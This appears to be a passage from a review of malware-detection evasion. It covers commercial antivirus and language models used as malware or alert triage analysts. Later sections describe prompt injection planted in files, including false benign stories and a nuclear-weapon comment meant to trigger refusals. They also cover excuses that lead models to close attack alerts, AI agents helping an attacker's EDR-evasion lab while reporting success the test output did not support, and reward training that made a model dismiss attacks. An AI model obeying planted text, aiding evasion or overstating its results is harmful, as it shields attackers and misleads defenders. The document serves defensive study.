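One experiment shows how easily a headline figure can exaggerate the effect of evasion on commercial engines. In *Measuring Vulnerabilities of Malware Detectors with Explainability-Guided Evasion Attacks*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2021) attacked a boosted-tree model for Android apps that used Drebin features. With full knowledge of the model, they altered the 75 features that seemed most useful for changing its verdicts. For comparison, they also altered 75 features chosen only by how often they occur in harmless and malicious apps. They then scanned the apps with 60 engines on VirusTotal.

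| Apps | Detection rate of the boosted trees | Average number of engines that flagged an app |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 96.87% | 33.69 of 60 |
| 75 features chosen by frequency | 76.88% | 27.35 of 60 |
| 75 features chosen using the model | 14.36% | 23.31 of 60 |

Sun and colleagues report that their attack bypassed an average of 36.69 of the 60 engines. That figure counts every engine that didn't flag the altered app, including the average of 26.31 that had already missed the original. The attack therefore reduced the number of detections by about 10, or 31% of the original number, compared with an 85% reduction for the boosted trees.

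With the simpler choice of features, the boosted trees lost 21% of their detections and the engines lost 19%. Using the model to choose the features therefore helped far more against the model than against the engines. Some of the engines' loss may not come from the added features. Rebuilding an app changes its fingerprint, so an engine that recognises exact copies of known malware would miss the rebuilt app even if no features were added. Scanning apps rebuilt without added features would show how large this effect is.

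Individual engines varied widely around the average. Sun and colleagues excluded ten engines that had caught fewer than half of the original apps. The stronger attack did not affect five of the remaining 50, but it reduced detection by more than 60% for some others.

#### Broken files and random changes

Two earlier attacks on Windows malware also lowered the number of detections on VirusTotal, according to the summary by Košťál and Jureček. In a test with 200 files, GAMMA reduced the average number of engines that flagged a file from 46.6 to 34.5. An early reinforcement-learning attack by Anderson and colleagues reduced the median for one collection from 54 of 65 engines to 26.

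The second result may overstate the loss of detection. In *MAB-MALWARE*, Song, Li and colleagues (2020) applied single changes from Anderson and colleagues' tool to malware and compared how the files behaved in a sandbox before and after. Only 93 of 253 altered files still behaved as they had originally. If many of the files scanned on VirusTotal no longer worked, some of the engines that passed them had not missed any working malware. Košťál and Jureček didn't check whether their files worked either, so the drops in detection they measured may also be too large.

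Training the attack on a research model also helped little against commercial engines. In the test by Anderson and colleagues, random changes reduced the median to 16 engines, more than the trained attack did. Košťál and Jureček describe a similar result for AMG, an attack generator that had got about half of its files past EMBER. On average, AMG got 2.31% of its files past commercial engines on VirusTotal, compared with 11.65% for random changes.

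### Tests on installed products

Song and colleagues installed three leading antivirus products on their own virtual machines instead of using VirusTotal. They used free versions with default settings and tested only the part of each product that scans a file before it runs. Their reinforcement-learning attack got almost all malware past MalConv and 74.4% past EMBER. In a test with 1,000 files, it got between 32% and 48% past the antivirus products, depending on the product. Kozák and Jureček give 48.3% as the figure for commercial products, which matches the highest of the three results.

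These rates count only files that the target had caught before the attack. The attack optimised the files against each product directly. When Song and colleagues instead tested the products on files made to fool a research model, fewer than 7% evaded detection. More than 80% of files made to fool one research model also fooled another, which is surprisingly high, since other tests found poor transfer between EMBER and MalConv.

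An attack that suits a particular product can be far more successful. MalwareTotal, one of the tools that Košťál and Jureček later used, evaded two commercial products at rates of 92.6% and 98.5% in its developers' tests, while GAMMA reached only 17.3% and 14.9% against the same two. The difference between research models and commercial products therefore depends heavily on the attack, and a low evasion rate doesn't prove that a product is hard to evade.

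#### Four engines in April 2026

*PhantomCall* reports the most recent figures for named engines. The team installed four engines on 24 April 2026 and scanned 5,029 files altered by PhantomCall and 5,029 altered by MalGuise. The PhantomCall files had all evaded MalGraph or MalConv. The table shows the share of altered files each engine missed.

| Engine | PhantomCall | MalGuise |
|---|---|---|
| Bitdefender | 14.3% | 15.5% |
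| Microsoft Defender | 18.3% | 15.8% |
| Norton | 17.1% | 15.3% |
| ClamAV | 74.3% | 74.8% |

The three commercial engines detected more than 80% of files that had fooled a research model. The PhantomCall team explains that both attacks leave a program's original imports and text strings in place, which other kinds of detector can recognise. They also credit behavioural analysis and cloud-based models. But the test consisted of static file scans, so behaviour at run time can't explain the results, and the Defender scan used only local signatures and rules.

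ClamAV, an open-source engine, relies on signatures alone, and the team attributes its poor result to the attack changing the bytes those signatures matched. But the published results don't include how many of the original files each engine detected. If ClamAV had no signature for most of them, it would have missed them without any attack. The similar results for PhantomCall and MalGuise fit this explanation, since an engine that misses the original will usually miss both altered versions too. The commercial engines may also have missed some of the original files, so 14–18% may overstate what the attacks achieved against them.

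### What a scan measures

VirusTotal, in *Why don't you have statistics comparing antivirus performance?*, advises against using its results to compare products. Its engines are command-line versions, which may lack the behavioural analysis and firewalls of the desktop products, so an engine may look weaker on VirusTotal than it is on a customer's computer. VirusTotal also says that companies often configure their engines specially for the site, for example with stricter rules or signatures still being tested, so an engine may flag files that the commercial product would let through.

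*Maat* (2020) reports that in September 2019, the BitDefender engine on VirusTotal detected none of ten randomly chosen malicious Android apps, while the version in Google's app store detected seven. VirusTotal was running an edition made for Windows malware. Ten apps are too few to estimate either version's detection rate, but the results show that the two versions were different detectors.

#### When the malware runs

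A product can also stop a file that its first scan missed. To test this, Song and colleagues altered 30 ransomware samples so that they evaded the static scanners, then ran them on machines protected by the three products. Two products blocked all 30. The third blocked none while offline, and the ransomware encrypted the files on the machine. The same product detected all 30 when online, apparently because it relied heavily on the company's servers.

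The static evasion rates of 32–48% therefore do not measure how many computers the malware would infect, which depends on the products' later layers of defense and, for at least one product, on an internet connection. The test is small and several years old, but it is one of the few to track altered malware through a whole commercial product.

#### Verdicts that change

Engines' verdicts also change over time. VirusTotal forwards malware to the companies whose engines missed it, so a file that gets through today may be detected next week.

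Comparing detection before and after an attack is unfair to the engines in one respect. The original malware has often been public for years, so companies have had time to write signatures for it. Song and colleagues used only samples that more than 80% of engines on VirusTotal already flagged. The altered version is a new file that no company has seen. Some of the fall in detection comes from this newness, and an engine might recover within days, but a single scan can't show whether it does.

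Song and colleagues kept their files off the site because training on uploaded files can weaken a detector. If a company's system labels altered malware as harmless and then trains on it, the detector can learn to treat such files as harmless. Košťál and Jureček simulated this with their own boosted-tree classifiers. When files wrongly labelled as harmless made up 0.5% of the training data, the share of altered malware that evaded the classifier rose from 26.1% to 92.8%. Its F1 score on ordinary files stayed at 0.996, so a routine test would not have revealed the problem.

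With correct labels, the same kind of training made evasion harder. It still helped in most cases when a tenth of the added files were mislabeled, but on the collection sorted by family, evasion increased once a fifth were. Sharing missed malware therefore improves detection only if most of the labels are right. The experiment doesn't show how often wrong labels increase evasion in practice, since antivirus companies can compare many sources before they label a file.

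#### Unknown models inside the products

Because the products' internal models are unknown, an evasion can have several causes. Song and colleagues looked for the smallest change that got each file past each product. Changing a single byte was enough for 33 files against one product, 32 against another and three against the last. A product that no longer detects a file after such a change was probably relying on an exact fingerprint of all or part of the file. Such an evasion gives no information about the product's learned model, if it has one.

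Song and colleagues inferred from the other successful changes that one product relied mainly on signatures, while the other two probably also used machine learning. The inference is reasonable but indirect, because an analyst's rule and a learned model can respond to the same change. None of the three companies confirmed what its product contained.

The verdicts of VirusTotal engines aren't always independent. Some groups of engines tend to give the same verdicts, so an attack that evades ten more engines hasn't necessarily evaded ten different detectors.

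### Attackers testing against real products

Real attackers can test their malware on installed products too, and the antivirus company Sophos found one doing so. In *Pointing a Cursor at evading detection*, Sophos describes a laboratory of virtual machines where the attacker tested malware against endpoint detection and response (EDR) software, which monitors programs while they run. One machine ran Sophos's own software, another ran CrowdStrike's, and a third had no EDR software, for comparison. The attacker also targeted Windows Defender. Help Net Security reported the discovery on 2 June 2026 in *Sophos uncovers AI-powered malware lab built for EDR evasion*.

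AI agents, one of which used Claude Opus 4.5, helped write the code, run the tests and record the results. A person reviewed the results and decided what to try next. The laboratory produced nearly 80 software modules to test more than 70 ways of avoiding detection. Sophos links the work to known ransomware attacks and data theft.

The agents reported many failures at first and, after several rounds, almost universal success. Sophos found that the documented test output did not necessarily support the reported success, and could not tell why. The agents may have misjudged the results, or the records may be incomplete. Sophos discovered the laboratory through alerts that the files had triggered, so at least some of the malware was detected.

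Sophos is describing attempts to evade its own product, so it has an interest in the outcome. It published no count of trials or detections, so neither the attacker's claim nor Sophos's doubts gives an evasion rate. The case also doesn't show whether the attacker fooled a learned model, because the attacker tested against the whole EDR product, which combines several kinds of detection.

Commercial antivirus supports the research assumption that an attacker can test malware repeatedly against the product itself, so defenders can't assume that attackers have to work from a substitute model. Song and colleagues gave their attack this access, which made evasion far more successful than transferring files from a research model.

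### AI-linked malware on customers' computers

In *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026), Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, examined how much AI-related malware reaches real targets. It collected 405 samples and searched for them in data from the company's customers' computers. Only 12 (3%) appeared there, and the company's product raised an alert for every one. Most of the others were demonstrations by researchers, files that companies had used to test their own defences, or ordinary malware with an AI brand in its name.

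Unit 42's 12 samples included malware that a language model had helped to write, malware that used AI in some other way, and malware that only pretended to be an AI product. Unlike the adversarial samples in the experiments above, these files are not known to have been optimised against a particular detector. Unit 42's conclusion that existing defences caught them "using the same mechanisms that stop conventional malware" therefore doesn't show how well those defences would work against an attack like MalGuise.

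Twelve detections out of 12 is also a weak basis for a detection rate. Even if the samples were independent, a product that detects only 78% of such malware would catch all 12 about one time in 20. They were not, since the list includes eight versions of the FunkSec ransomware (the text counts seven). The 405 samples also came from malware that somebody had already identified, so the data can't show how much went unnoticed.

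The search used data from customers' computers covering December 2024 to June 2025, more than a year before the report appeared. It could not have found malware released after June 2025, so the 3% doesn't describe the situation in August 2026.

One of the 12 samples, a fake recipe app that reached more than 50 organisations, shows how layers can compensate for each other. Its valid-looking digital signature from a software publisher at first kept the static check from flagging it. The product then detected that the publisher was unusual among the customer's programs and that the file's contents looked compressed or encrypted. Sandbox analysis confirmed that the app was malicious, and the product blocked it. A test that recorded only the first static verdict would have counted this file as an evasion.

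## Language models as malware analysts

Antivirus engines usually return a verdict and perhaps a name for the malware. A large language model, a neural network trained on vast amounts of text, can also explain in plain language what a file seems to do. VirusTotal's Code Insight and Microsoft's Copilot in Defender already offer such explanations, as Choi, Jung and colleagues (2026) note in *ALIBI*. These models are used for triage, the first sorting of unknown files into those to clear, block or examine further.

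### What the model receives and returns

Most programs are too long for a language model to read in full, so other software selects the evidence first. *TRIAGE-CPG* (Sava, Küchler and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a decompiler turns the program back into readable code and a fixed formula picks about a tenth of its functions. The model analyses these, can request up to 30 more, and then gives its verdict. The best model read about 40 functions per program, out of an average of 1,000.

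In *MARS*, Choi (2026) gave the models extracted features instead, such as headers, imported functions, text strings and signature details. Choi also tried adding a report of each program's behaviour in a virtual machine, but only for 20 files and with mixed results.

The model outputs a one-word verdict, usually with a written explanation. Sava and colleagues allow "benign", "suspicious" and "malicious", and a "suspicious" file gets deeper analysis. The models in both studies were given written instructions, called a prompt, and had no special training on labelled malware.

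A language model's one-word verdict has no threshold to adjust, unlike a trained classifier's score. Prompting the model for a confidence score may not help, since the small models Canale trained to sort security alerts output 0.9 for every answer.

Choi tried to restore a threshold by having the model list separate claims about a file, each with a category and a severity. A fixed formula then scored the file:

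$$S(x) = \sum_{c} w_c\, m_c,$$

where $w_c$ is the weight of claim $c$'s category and $m_c$ rises with its severity. A file passed as harmless if $S(x)$ was below a threshold. This was less accurate than asking for a verdict directly, by 3.7 to 20.9 percentage points depending on the model.

### Results on unaltered files

Sava and colleagues tested eight models on 600 Windows programs, half of them malicious. The best overall, Gemini 3.1 Pro, called 65% of the malware malicious and another 12% suspicious. It also called 4% of the harmless programs malicious. At these rates, if 10% of files were malware, more than a third of the files it called malicious would be harmless. Gemma 4 26B caught 88% of the malware but also flagged 63% of the harmless programs.

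Choi tested six language models on 1,195 Windows and Linux programs. The table shows how often the models classified a Windows program as suspicious or malicious when asked for a direct verdict.

| Model | Malware flagged | Harmless programs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.3% | 18.5% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 96.7% | 0.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 95.3% | 10.4% |
| GLM-5.2 | 91.7% | 1.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 85.0% | 2.4% |
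| Gemma4-31B | 76.7% | 1.7% |

The false alarm rate depends on more than the model. DeepSeek V4 Pro flagged 2.4% of harmless programs here, but in the test by Sava and colleagues, which used different files, evidence and instructions, it called two thirds of the harmless programs suspicious or malicious.

Choi's collection was easy to classify, which makes Qwen's result less impressive than it looks. Most of the 32-bit Windows programs were malicious, and most of the 64-bit ones were harmless. A small classifier that used only the processor type, file size, entropy, and whether the file was packed or signed reached a balanced accuracy of 93.6% on the Windows programs, while the six language models averaged 92.4%.

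*A Decompilation-Driven Framework for Malware Detection with Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a trained classifier using boosted trees reached 98.5% accuracy on data from 2017, compared with 80.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. On data from 2025, Gemini caught 71 of 120 malicious files. Further training raised this to 101, but false alarms rose from 4 to 6 of 28 harmless files.

Language models can also give different verdicts on the same program. Choi ran the same 30 Windows programs through three models ten times. Gemini 2.5 Flash was consistent about whether to raise an alert for only 21 programs, and the most consistent model was for 27. A small change in detection under attack may therefore be ordinary variation between runs.

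### Sorting alerts instead of files

In a November 2026 study that also tested MalConv, Canale used language models to sort security alerts rather than files. Canale simulated a company with 200 employees and planted attacks in its logs. Other software combined suspicious events into alerts. The language model then received each alert with up to 25 of the events behind it and details of the people and devices involved. It could close an alert by calling it benign with a confidence of at least 0.7.

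One two-day simulation contained 73 attacks, and the software had detected 39 of them before the model received any alerts. Precision here is the share of remaining alerts that concerned a real attack.

| Model | Attacks still detected | False alarms per day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39 of 73 | 32.7 | 57.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 22 of 73 | 2.7 | 87.9% |
| Flash-Lite with stricter limits | 28 of 73 | 7.3 | 79.6% |
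| Gemini 4 | 27 of 73 | 3.3 | 88.4% |

Both models removed about 90% of the false alarms, but they also closed every alert for 12 to 17 of the detected attacks, a loss that precision alone would not show. The stricter limits let Flash-Lite close an alert only if its confidence was at least 0.9 and the alert's risk score was below 0.9.

Attackers control some of the text in these alerts, such as the commands they run. Planting instructions to the model in this text rarely worked. Plausible excuses worked better, especially when the attacker could see the verdict and try again. Flash-Lite closed the alerts for 19 of 46 attacks without any planted text. Of the other 27, it closed 22% after one attempt and 56% within eight. Gemini 4 closed 4 of 28 without planted text and 17% of the others after one attempt. Allowing up to four attempts did not raise that percentage.

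Canale then limited what the model could decide. In three simulations, the other software detected 127 of 209 attacks, and a fixed rule sent the most serious alerts straight to analysts. Only 25 attacks depended on the model's verdict. Gemini 4 missed none of them and cut false alarms from 17.8 to 5.8 a day. An attacker who adapted the planted text failed to hide any of seven attacks, because each had another alert that the text couldn't reach. But in three more simulations without this attacker, the model missed four attacks.

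Training a model for the job can make it too willing to close alerts. Canale used a reward of +1 for closing a false alarm and −1 for closing an attack. Sending an alert for review earned 0 for a false alarm and +0.5 for an attack. If an alert has probability $p$ of being an attack, closing it earns more on average when

$$(1-p) - p > 0.5p,$$

which means whenever $p < 0.4$. On types of attack missing from its training, a small model wrongly closed 36% of attack alerts before this reward training and 43–86% after it, over six runs. Canale suspects that the reward caused the rise but could not test this directly.

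### Text written for the model

Unlike a classifier that uses EMBER features, a language model reads a file's text itself, along with the analyst's instructions, and can't reliably distinguish the two. An attacker can therefore plant instructions for the model or a false explanation of the program in the file, which is known as prompt injection. The planted text never has to run, so it need not affect what the malware does.

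Choi and colleagues added a false story to each of 50 malicious Windows programs, presenting it as legitimate software, without changing the program's code or imports. Gemini 2.5 Pro had classified 35 of the original programs as malicious. After the change, it classified 30 of those 35 as benign. Direct orders to the model, planted in the same programs, changed none of the 35 verdicts to benign.

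GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 never called any of the 35 altered programs benign, but GPT-5.5 Pro gave 71% of them a verdict less severe than "malicious", and Claude Opus 4.7 did so for 43%. The attack may not have caused all of these weaker verdicts, because Choi and colleagues chose the programs based on Gemini's original verdicts, not the other two models'.

The story left the suspicious evidence in the file and only changed how Gemini interpreted it. Language models lack the safeguard against added content that non-negative networks have, so nothing limits how much weight they give a reassuring sentence.

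*A First Look at System One Decision Models for Malware Detection* (2026) measured detection at thresholds meant to flag 1% of harmless files. Planting text among a file's extracted strings cut one system's detection rate from 89.5% to 52.0%. The most robust system's rate fell only from 88% to 72%, but it also flagged 23% of harmless files containing the same text, instead of the intended 1%. The planted text shifted 70.5% of malware verdicts towards "benign", but only 11% of the answers to narrower questions about the files.

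Choi's results in *MARS* also suggest that changing what the evidence seems to show lowers detection more than inserting instructions does. Choi altered the extracted evidence for 182 files and averaged the results over three models. Removing telltale details lowered detection by 10.0 percentage points, and adding harmless-looking material lowered it by 4.4. Inserting instructions had no clear effect on average.

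### GuardBreaker and other attempts in real malware

In August 2026, the antivirus company ESET found malware that seemed designed to make an AI analyst refuse to continue. Help Net Security's *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware* reported the discovery, and ESET's *GuardBreaker* (2026) describes it in more detail. UAC-0099, a Russia-aligned group, had used a malicious script against a target in Ukraine. The script contained a comment, which had no effect on how it ran, asking for help building a nuclear weapon. ESET believes the group hoped that an AI scanner would refuse the request and stop before it reached the malicious code.

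No public report identifies a product or model that GuardBreaker has been shown to fool. ESET inferred the comment's purpose from its text. There is some evidence that such text can fail. In *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 recognised inert planted text, including weapons-related phrases, as dead code or prompt injection in all seven tests. But this result covers only one model, which was asked to make disguised code readable, not to judge whether a file was malicious.

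A refusal helps the attacker only if the surrounding system then lets the file through. A model can also fail to answer by accident. In Choi's study, 11 malicious files got no verdict from any of the six models because the software had extracted too much text from them. Choi counted these files as missed.

Other attackers have planted different kinds of text. *Ignore all instructions and read this blog* (Fetterman, 2026) describes 84 samples from four malware families that Cisco's Talos research group collected between January 2025 and July 2026. The earliest family contained a comment telling AI tools that the script was harmless, and nine other scripts later reused it word for word. ESET mentions a software package that repeated one phrase tens of thousands of times, apparently to fill the model's input before the model reached the malicious code.

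In Talos's tests, the most successful techniques steered the result in the attacker's favour in about 35% of runs. This figure isn't an evasion rate for the 84 samples.

Fetterman points out that planted text is always detectable because it has to be readable, but a filter still has to tell it apart from a program's ordinary text. *When Binaries Talk Back* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) cites an experiment in which planted text got past both a pattern filter and a neural classifier trained to find it.

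Neither ESET nor Talos gives a commercial AI analyst's detection rate before and after someone adds such text. Sava and colleagues measured false positives but tested no attacks. Choi and colleagues altered real programs but included no harmless ones, so they could not measure false positives. *A First Look at System One Decision Models for Malware Detection* reports both detection and false positive rates, but its planted text went into the extracted strings, not into the files.

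### How defenders can respond

Fetterman's main advice is to treat text inside a file as evidence and never as an instruction. Santos-Grueiro tested this with two models that help analysts reverse-engineer programs. Planted text led the models to propose an unsafe action in 35 of 40 cases. Presenting the file's contents strictly as data reduced this to 15 cases. A check outside the model blocked those 15 actions and still allowed all 40 legitimate requests from analysts.

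A model can treat text in a file as data and still accept false claims in it. Choi and colleagues added a warning that the text might come from an attacker and an instruction to verify its claims. Gemini then judged 15 of the 35 altered programs (43%) benign, down from 29. Choi and colleagues recommend that other software check such claims first, for example by verifying a digital signature instead of accepting text that says the file is signed.

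Several analysis tools can also repeat the same planted text, and the repetition looks like independent confirmation. In Santos-Grueiro's test, a rule that counted each tool's output separately accepted 23 of 40 false claims. Grouping outputs from the same place in the file reduced this to zero and kept all 40 well-supported claims. Multimodal detectors have a similar problem when their modalities come from the same bytes.

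ESET advises companies to treat a language model's refusal to answer as a reason for further checks and not to let one model decide alone whether code is safe, according to ITmedia's *マルウェアに「核兵器の作り方を教えて」 AIによるコード解析を止めさせる新手口「GuardBreaker」* (2026), a Japanese news report. But a refusal is poor evidence that a file is malicious. In *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026), models refused 12.2% of requests from people defending computer systems in an official competition. If refusals were as common in file triage, escalating them would add about 122,000 files to the analysts' queue for every million scanned.

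Juraj Janosik, who heads ESET's AI work, told Help Net Security that companies should also keep other layers of defence, such as sandboxes and behavioural analysis, some of which may be cheaper and more reliable than complex AI models. ESET sells layered products, so it has an interest in this advice. But in a system built like the standard version of OBELISK, a story that misleads the language model couldn't clear a file that another layer had already flagged.
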